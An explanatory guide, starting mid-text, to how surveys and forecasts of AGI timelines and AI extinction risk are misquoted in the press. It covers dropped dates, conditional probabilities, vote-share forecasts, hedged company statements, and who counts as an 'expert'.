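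Academic authors do much the same. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that reported a date for human-level AI, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. The sample is small, but the authors can be expected to have read at least the abstract.

A writer with the opposite taste could take the other half of the abstract and produce this:

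> AI Experts Predict Machines Won't Be Able to Do Every Job Until 2116

This headline is as accurate as the PYMNTS headline, since it comes from the same survey, uses the same kind of date and simplifies about as much. Its readers would conclude that their grandchildren could count on finding work that machines can't do, while readers of the 2047 headline might wonder whether to retrain. Neither group would guess that the other headline was possible. Each headline is a selective quotation because seeing both dates would probably change its readers' conclusions.

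People who quote only one date have mostly chosen the earlier one, 2047. They may have done so without any wish to exaggerate, because the HLMI result comes first in the paper and is easier to explain, and the date falls within the lifetime of most readers.

### Is HLMI closer to what readers mean by AGI?

A journalist could argue that a story about AGI can leave out FAOL because HLMI is the survey's version of AGI. This argument has some merit. People usually define AGI by what a machine can do, as HLMI does, and few mean the point at which the last occupation becomes automatable. The HLMI date is also based on more than twice as many answers. And if some respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had replaced everyone, the 2116 date is partly a forecast of adoption rather than of what machines can do.

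But HLMI isn't AGI either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls it "a very high bar", because machines have to do all tasks, not only intellectual ones, and do them both better and more cheaply than people. A system that could do most cognitive work as well as people would be AGI by the usual definition, but it wouldn't be HLMI if it couldn't wire a house, or could do so only at twice an electrician's price. A researcher could therefore expect AGI in 2035 and HLMI in 2047 without contradiction. The PYMNTS headline's phrase "human-level intelligence" doesn't make this distinction, so it could make AGI seem further away than some respondents think it is, even though the headline uses the earlier of the survey's two dates.

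The high bar for HLMI is a weak reason to quote its 2047 date for AGI. The argument is that if AGI is easier than HLMI, and HLMI is no harder than FAOL, then AGI should come first, which makes 2047 the closer of the two dates. But by the same logic, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, and respondents put them 69 years apart. Since their forecasts didn't follow this logic for the two events the survey asked about, there is no particular reason to assume they would for AGI, which it didn't ask about.

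The FAOL answers may also be the more considered ones. Those respondents had just thought about specific jobs, including the hardest one they could name, while the HLMI respondents judged all human tasks at once. More thought doesn't guarantee a better forecast, and going through obstacles one by one can make people too pessimistic. But a writer who drops the 2116 date as the odd one out is assuming that the quicker answer was better, and the survey provides no evidence for that.

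So the defence justifies putting HLMI first in a story about AGI, but not leaving FAOL out, because readers can also use the 69-year gap to judge how much confidence to place in 2047. A date that can move by decades when the question is worded with "occupation" instead of "task" is a rough guess, and a reader who sees only the one date can't know that.

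## Check which probability and conditions were left out

A date from a carefully worded question can still mislead if a writer leaves out its probability or an assumption the forecasters had to make. For example, "Experts expect AGI around 2050" leaves out both.

The date comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, an expert panel survey whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published on 2 June 2026. It applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

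The panel's definition of AGI is stricter than Lee's summary suggests. Besides staying within the cost limit, the system has to be commercially available and outperform 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation.

A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, the first year a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder to meet in that the system has to beat the best person, not just most professionals, but easier in that it sets no limit on cost. A writer should use the definition in the body of the post, which is much more precise.

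### What the condition does to the date

The overall chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that it happens before 2100 multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it happens by that year.

| | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the column's figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall chance would reach 50% in 2057 or 2058 if the probability rises steadily between those years.

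Someone who reads that experts expect AGI around 2050 will probably think AGI is more likely than not by then, but the panel's answers imply a chance of about 40%. The institute's own heading makes this misreading easy because it gives the experts' view as AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition on that median appears only in the text underneath.

A difference of seven or eight years is small compared with the 69 years between the answers to the two ESPAI questions. The condition matters so little here only because the experts think it will probably be met. If they had given a 45% chance of AGI before 2100, their conditional median could still have been 2050, but they would not have thought AGI more likely than not by any year this century.

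The calculation is also approximate, because the median chance and the median year can come from different people. Suppose a three-member panel gave these hypothetical answers.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ben | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Carla | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is only 27%. Most of the gap comes from Carla's answers. She doubts that AGI will arrive this century, but thinks that if it does, today's methods will have produced it, so it will come soon. Multiplying the medians would give exactly the right answer if the people who most doubted AGI would arrive also always gave the latest dates. Checking whether they did requires the panelists' individual answers, so a careful writer would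 say "the late 2050s" and call it an estimate.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute also asked panelists to predict how their own panel would answer. It reported the result as a forecast about AI itself, a "23% chance" of rapid progress, and later withdrew that claim.

The survey described three versions of the world at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" version, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the "slow" version, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The "moderate" version lies in between.

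On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best match and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The error appeared in both the institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and its launch post.

One objection, made by Bouchard (2025) in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, was that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left no option for people who expected much less. Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Presenting so much progress as the minimum could have raised everyone's expectations.

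An author of the white paper replied that a world with less progress than the "slow" version would still match "slow" best, and that the panelists were capable of seeing this. Some people had complained of the opposite problem, that the "slow" version had already come true. The reply explains which option a sceptic should choose, but not whether the options themselves changed people's forecasts. To find out, the institute would have to show another group a different set. It has seen wording make an enormous difference before. In a survey it published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples such as being struck by lightning. (The author of the reply regards that as a separate problem, peculiar to very small probabilities.)

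Bouchard also noted that the institute had left out the words "best match". The world could be closer to the "rapid" version than to the other two without AI having cured any cancers. Giving the whole list of achievements a 23% chance therefore goes beyond what the question covered. The institute quickly agreed to put the qualifier back.

The more damaging objection was that 23% wasn't a probability at all. The blogger titotal, who took up the argument in December 2025, showed that a forecast of how a panel will vote depends on two things: what the forecaster thinks will happen, and how well they think the panel will recognise it. The same answer can therefore come from very different beliefs, as two invented panelists show:

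- One thinks there is only a 4% chance of rapid progress, but considers the rest of the panel excitable. If progress is rapid, 90% of them will say so, and if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected share is 4% of 90 plus 96% of 20, or about 23%.
- Another thinks there is a 40% chance of rapid progress, but considers the panel hard to impress. Half of them will say "rapid" if it happens, and 5% if it doesn't. The expected share is 40% of 50 plus 60% of 5, which is also 23%.

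Both gave the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. Under a rule that penalised the absolute error, the best answers would have been 20% and 5%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

Many panelists may have misunderstood what the survey was asking. The question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end, and one superforecaster who took part later admitted to misreading it. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the institute's original sentence was roughly right by accident, but we can't tell from the answers whether they did.

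By 2 December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the "rapid" version. The new wording matches the question, but it is hard to see how a reader should use it.

The institute asked in this roundabout way so that it could check which forecasters were accurate. People may still be arguing in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, also told titotal that the error had little effect on the white paper, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. This seems a fair defence of the white paper, but it does less for people who never read it, and titotal replied that readers commonly pick individual findings out of reports and that this one was "a prime target". Only a handful of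 the 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the worst of this because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer still depends partly on what panelists think of each other. In titotal's example, someone puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of announcing it if it doesn't. That person should give a 36% chance that the panel will say "rapid". The 80% and 2050 figures are also forecasts of a vote about AGI, although over 75 years the difference between forecasting the vote and forecasting AGI itself probably matters less.

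### One study, two impressions

The press picked out the finding, as titotal feared. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The institute had published the percentage in that form, but Gizmodo went further by treating the "rapid" scenario as the companies' own forecast. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had predicted AI that is better than people at almost everything, in different years and without mentioning novels or cancer. In April 2026, four months after the institute's correction, the story still had the old claim.

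The 23% figure isn't evidence of how likely experts think the companies are to be right about 2030. A reader of that story would still conclude that most experts think the companies are wrong. That may well be true, and the story fairly adds that experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI before.

The same study could also make AGI look close. *Odds of AGI by 2040*, a post by the podcaster Krohn (2025), puts some of the study's results under the heading "AGI by 2040". The main number there is a chance of about 33% that AI will reach Level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at Level 8, and Level 9 is for technologies that change a civilisation, such as the printing press. Krohn reasonably describes this as the kind of impact we could anticipate from AGI, but the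 panelists forecast AI's impact, not whether AGI would be invented. AI could reach Level 9 without being AGI, and AGI invented in 2039 might not have enough time to reach it by 2040.

The panel seems to treat forecasts of AI's impact and forecasts of AGI as different. In the eighth wave, experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their answers about AGI imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from multiplying medians. Still, a writer who used the impact forecast as an AGI forecast would probably make AGI look much more likely than these experts think it is.

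### How likely is "expect"?

LEAP gives numbers, but companies usually use words such as "expect" and "could", so readers have to guess the probability. Anthropic has used several such words for the arrival of "powerful AI", which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work on a task alone for days or weeks.

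In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy. The submission (Anthropic, 2025) and the web post announcing it word the forecast date differently. Both cite *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or might take much longer |
| Submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
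| Submission, opening page | "will be built during this Administration" |
| Web post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |

The web post presents its sentence as something Amodei wrote in the essay, but the essay makes a much weaker claim. Redwood Research noticed this and thought "could" might mean only a probability above 25%, well below what "we expect" suggests. It assumed about 50% for the sake of argument and put its own estimate at 6%. It read the sentence about "this Administration", which ends in January 2029, as implying perhaps 80%.

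Summaries of Anthropic's forecast vary with the wording the writer started from. AiNews wrote in *Anthropic Urges U.S. Action on AI Security, Economy, and Infrastructure* that powerful AI "could emerge as early as 2026 or 2027", in line with the submission. Redwood Research started from the web post and wrote that Anthropic has an official timeline and expects AGI by early 2027. Anthropic published both documents in the same month, so AiNews and Redwood can each cite Anthropic for their version.

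Anthropic's leaders seem to have moved between "will" and "could" without treating the difference as important, so the web post may not have been just a careless summary of the submission. Amodei had said at Davos in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" AI systems better than almost all humans at almost all things. A month after the submission, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that it "could happen" by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

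The missing probability matters when somebody wants to judge whether Anthropic was right. Redwood Research proposed counting the prediction as false if AI is clearly not capable enough by the start of July 2027. A miss would be the most likely result if Anthropic meant 25%, and so would be weak evidence about its judgement, but it would be a serious mistake if Anthropic meant 90%. A writer who quotes "expect" without "could" has decided for the reader which probability Anthropic meant.

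Qualifiers are also easy to cut. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". Fortune (2026) reported that it "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years". Fortune's "may" keeps some of the uncertainty, but readers can't tell from it how much later Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive.

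### How "plausible" became "predicts"

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper published in April, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI systems would be developed, but that "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030". They used the date to plan safety work. If there is even a 10% chance that AGI will come within five years, a company should work on safety measures it can put in place quickly, and can't rely on research that may take decades.

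The forecasts that Shah and colleagues reviewed don't amount to a prediction of AGI by 2030 either. One, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a 15% chance by 2030 of AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, and a median of 2040. Another gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. They cited the ESPAI surveys' date of 2047 for AI that can do every task, but not the much later date for every occupation. Their best support for an early date was a forecast about conversation, in which Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that a program would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. They concluded that a wide range of dates was plausible, including early ones.

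The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, leaves out the uncertainty that the text includes. Nolan writes in the first sentence that AGI "could plausibly arrive by 2030" and later quotes the researchers' uncertainty in full. Clark (2025) does the same on a smaller scale in the newsletter *Import AI 407*, with "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030" in the title and "a possibility" a few lines down.

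An AiNews story, *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report*, attributes this quotation to Google DeepMind's paper: "We anticipate the development of an Exceptional AGI" before the end of the decade. "Exceptional AGI" is the paper's term for a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But the paper's sentence about developing one "before the end of the current decade" only explains what the researchers mean by "short timelines". The story misquotes the paper by adding "We anticipate", which turns this definition into a forecast.

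Madhyamam Online's *Human-like intelligence by 2030* reported that the paper had "predicted" that AI could "permanently destroy humanity" by 2030. The researchers used the quoted phrase about destroying humanity to illustrate what they meant by severe harm, and gave no date for such harm.

Some coverage handled the forecast well. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Details All the Ways AGI Could Wreck the World*, wrote that the researchers "project that it could happen by 2030", which is a little strong but keeps the "could". Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) put the advice in the headline and left out the date, which came closest to the paper's purpose. Google (2025) itself said only that AGI "could be here within the coming years".

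Journalists could have quoted predictions that people at DeepMind had actually made. Nolan reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and one of the paper's 30 authors, has long given 2028 as his median forecast for AGI. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, had said a month earlier that AGI would likely arrive in five to ten years. The headline attributed a prediction to a paper that had avoided making one, but it didn't necessarily exaggerate what people at DeepMind believe, since Legg's forecast is earlier than the headline's.

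The same sentence from the paper could also have produced a headline such as "Google DeepMind 'highly uncertain' when AGI will arrive". The quotation would be accurate, but readers wouldn't suspect that the researchers were preparing for AGI to arrive within five years.

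## Check who the "experts" are

In 2023 several prominent writers and campaigners told the public that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The figure, from the 2022 round of ESPAI, is about risk rather than dates, but critics have checked it unusually closely, and the same checks work for AGI forecasts.

A reader needs to know how many people the organisers invited, how many took part, and how many answered the quoted question. The first two numbers are usually in a survey's methods section, but the third may appear only under a chart or in the published data.

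For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) responded, some only in part. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin traced that claim to a question that only 162 people answered, 81 of whom gave a chance of 10% or more.

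### How 81 answers became "half of AI researchers"

The 2022 survey had three questions about the worst outcomes.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of HLMI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | The main sample | Median 5%; 48% gave at least 10%, and 25% gave 0% |
| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 people from a random subset | Median 5% |
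| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 162 people from a random subset | Median 10% |

In their New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had given it a 10% chance of crashing. They then described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" and wrote that half of them put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more.

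Tristan Harris also made the claim in a talk. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* quotes him as saying that 50% of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance of extinction "from our inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in an essay quoted by Futurism, but didn't mention control.

Harris used the question about losing control, the only one of the three with a median of 10%. Extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason, but its median was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests that this could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that people find a specific story more plausible than a general one. A writer who picked the broader question would have reported that half of AI researchers give at least a 5% chance. Both questions also covered "disempowerment", which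 people could survive.

Harari and colleagues also made the respondents sound more important than they were. Anyone who had written a paper for one of the two conferences could receive an invitation, so the respondents weren't necessarily people who built AI systems, as the essay's comparison to airplane engineers suggested. If the essay relied on the same question as Harris's talk, "over 700" is more than four times the number of people who answered that question.

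Still, the claim is better supported than this might suggest. In the main sample, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, although the question mentioned extinction only as an example of one. In the much larger 2023 round, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. "Roughly half of those who answered" fairly describes how many gave at least 10%, but readers should also know that a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

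Sundin's correction can also mislead, by making it sound as if 96% of the people AI Impacts contacted refused to answer. The 162 people are about 4% of those contacted, but most of the 738 respondents never saw the question because the survey software chose at random who would get it. Using a random subset makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it. A result of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 162 answers, compared with about 4 points with 738.

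### The people who didn't reply

The 83% who didn't take part are a bigger worry, because they weren't a random group. If researchers who fear AI were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate how common that fear is.

Some researchers have explained why they stayed away from the 2023 round, or wished they had. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, says he read the questions and declined because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard, and she objected that AI Impacts had left out the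 main conferences on AI ethics.

In her reply for AI Impacts, Katja Grace, who runs the survey, argues that the invitation was too vague for most people to know that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest, although about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of worry about AI, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

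This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that half of researchers give a risk of 10% or more, because two groups can have the same median but different numbers of very worried people. It also doesn't rule out that people who find the subject silly stayed away. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents seemed to have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the true share is that high. If it were, and if all of them would have answered 0% and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share of researchers giving a risk of 10% or more would fall from 50% to about 46%.

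In a discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. In the 2022 survey, a result of 50% would then mean that only 25% of all those invited were worried. With an overall response rate of 17%, about 34% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others would have replied. That seems a big gap for a vague invitation to produce, and even then one researcher in four would see at least a 10% risk.

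Self-selection can have a much stronger effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the 2023 round of ESPAI. Before the event, their median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original question. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but they also point to the audience's self-selection.

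Medians are also misread as the share of researchers who are worried. Grace (2023) warned that "median 5%" doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect a disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* had made this mistake about the 2016 round, reporting that Grace's team surveyed 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The 1,634 is probably the number invited rather than the number who answered, since the round had 352 respondents and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives its response rate as 21%.

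### "Only 3%" and what the researchers were asked

A larger survey seems to contradict the claim that half of researchers are worried. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". The team, at University College London, emailed researchers who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between 20 June and 22 July 2024, so the answers were more than a year and a half old when the paper came out.

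| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question behind the 3% | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts gives the same survey a rate of 4%, which matches the number of people in the analysis, and contrasts it with 15% for its own 2023 survey. Both calculations are correct, but a comparison should count responses at the same stage in both surveys. AI Impacts' 17% for its 2022 survey includes unfinished responses, so it is more comparable to 7.6% than to 4%.

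The UCL team surveyed a broader population than AI Impacts did, including people in other sciences who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Unlike AI Impacts, it did not pay participants. The team acknowledges that some respondents may have taken part because they were interested in the subject.

The wording of the question matters more than any of this, because it asked for only one worry. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and categorized 3.4% of the written answers as existential risk. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for 10.6%, but that doesn't mean the other 89% of researchers are unconcerned about criminals using AI. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation, because it is already happening.

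The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. One answer under "safety" was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." The five categories total at most 12%, and probably less, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. Some of those answers may have had nothing to do with extinction, but a reader who sees only the 3.4% wouldn't know that a similar worry could be counted in another category.

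Karanam, a member of the team, went further than the data allow in a piece headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey suggests that few researchers put this threat first. They were positive about AI overall, with 87% saying that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. But the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation also reported that researchers think it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

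O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction, as ESPAI does, treats them as if they could predict it and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it can't measure how seriously people take their second or third worry. A writer who wants to know how worried researchers are about extinction needs both results and the wording of both questions.

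### A high response rate for a different question

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled AAAI fellows, who are honoured for contributing to the field over many years. His sample is hard to fault. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows replied (41%). He asked them only when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

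| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The fellows hadn't said whether it was a threat. Etzioni inferred that 92.5% of them could not be worried, because he considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon.

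Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was very worried about the risk from AI, was among those who had answered "more than 25 years." In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that if we ignored a risk because it was decades away, we should also ignore climate change. They suggested that the same data would support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable."

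Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Etzioni was criticising. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about risk, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This did address the right question, but "on balance bad" includes outcomes much less serious than a threat to humanity, and they didn't say how many of the 100 had replied. Bostrom's survey also covered other groups, with an overall response rate of 31%. At a conference on AGI, 64% of delegates completed it, and they typically gave earlier dates for human-level AI than other respondents. Pooling the groups therefore gave extra weight to the people who expected it soonest.

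In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said his article had offered "unique data". He didn't answer the objection that his poll hadn't asked about a threat. By 2019 the article had a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which still didn't match the poll's question.

### "Experts say" without a survey

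A headline can refer to "experts" when nobody has conducted a survey. Defense One published Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, on 19 November 2026, with a headline that continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The admission of error comes from one person, and the plural "experts" requires only two. A reader can check such a story by listing everyone it quotes, their jobs and what each of them predicted. Some may have forecast a different event, or only agreed that an early date is possible. Nextgov, a sister site, ran the same story under the same headline, so a search could return two articles that quote the same experts.

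Several well-known people had shortened their forecasts that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published the day before Croxton's story, collected new predictions from Christiano, who saw a risk of AI takeover within a year, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030, and from Lifland and colleagues. It also included a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics". A reporter could support an "experts say" headline by quoting any two of the people who had changed their minds or any two of the sceptics.

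Quoting famous people can also give readers the wrong idea of typical opinion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. These are all well above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of researchers. They are close to the survey's mean of 16.2%, but only because a minority of very high answers raised it.

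Some researchers choose experts for their surveys based on influence. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute selected experts whom policymakers and business leaders "would be most inclined to consult", as quoted by Gizmodo. This is a sensible way to find out what influential advisers think, but it doesn't produce a random sample of people who know about AI. "The average expert" in Gizmodo's headline therefore means the average member of a hand-picked panel.

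The word "experts" can also be unclear about what people are experts in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, reports the views of 350 foreign policy experts. They answered questions about who will have power over AI in 2035 and how countries will govern it, which people who study governments are well placed to judge. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

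The council also asked a technical question, how widely the ability to develop the most advanced AI would spread. 46% expected it to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to reach dozens of states and other groups. The council thinks this split probably reflects a disagreement about whether AI will keep improving mainly through more data and computing power. Foreign policy experts have no special knowledge of that. The council also didn't ask them when AGI would arrive, so a writer who cites "350 experts on AI's future" in a story about timelines is using their authority on a question they didn't answer.

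### Does the broadest group make the best forecasts?

Surveying a large and varied group helps, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Thousands of researchers are less likely to share one company's interests than a handful of executives are, and when many people guess independently, their errors partly cancel out. But errors cancel only if some people guess too high and others too low. If everyone makes the same mistake, the average will be wrong however many people are surveyed.

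Something like this seems to have happened with mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 round, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. The median forecast was about 28 years too late, even though more than 1,000 researchers took part.

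Superforecasters did even worse than AI researchers in Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters on LEAP expected AI to manage, by the end of the year, software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It got there in April. In an earlier case, given in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and it did so that July. (That website accompanies a book warning of extinction from AI, so it had a reason to choose a striking miss.)

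Todd's own mistakes suggest a cause. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether AI's faster improvement since 2024 would last, so Todd based many forecasts on a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most predictions. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Anyone who made the same cautious assumption would also have underestimated progress, however good their record of forecasting politics or economics.

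Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but this is a weak reason to prefer their dates for AGI. Eighteen months of fast progress is only one test, even if it includes many benchmarks, because the same acceleration raised all the scores. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate in such a period but not in a slow one. Leaders also have some control over what their companies release and when. And most of the cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

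Choosing specialists over a broad sample doesn't solve the problem either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, in which case specialists' views should count for more. But people who already worry are also more likely to study it, so a survey of specialists could mostly reach people who were worried before they studied it.

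The right group to quote therefore depends on the claim. A journalist who writes "AI researchers expect" needs a broad survey of AI researchers with a decent response rate, even if those researchers have recently underestimated AI progress. For an official deciding how soon to prepare for AGI, recent accuracy matters more, and the dates forecast by superforecasters and researchers may well be too late. The official should still see those dates, because the groups that underestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and 2026 could be right about the harder parts of AGI.

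## Check a claimed change between two dates

A claim that AGI forecasts have moved is harder to check than a single date, because the writer has chosen two figures instead of one. The two figures may describe different events, come from different people or be different kinds of date. Even when they match in these respects, a different starting point can turn a fall into a rise.

### Thirteen years in one

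In 2022 the AI researchers who answered ESPAI gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047. Writers often quote only the difference, saying that researchers brought their forecast for human-level AI forward by 13 years in one year. 80,000 Hours takes it as a sign that the researchers were as surprised as everyone else by the success of ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys.

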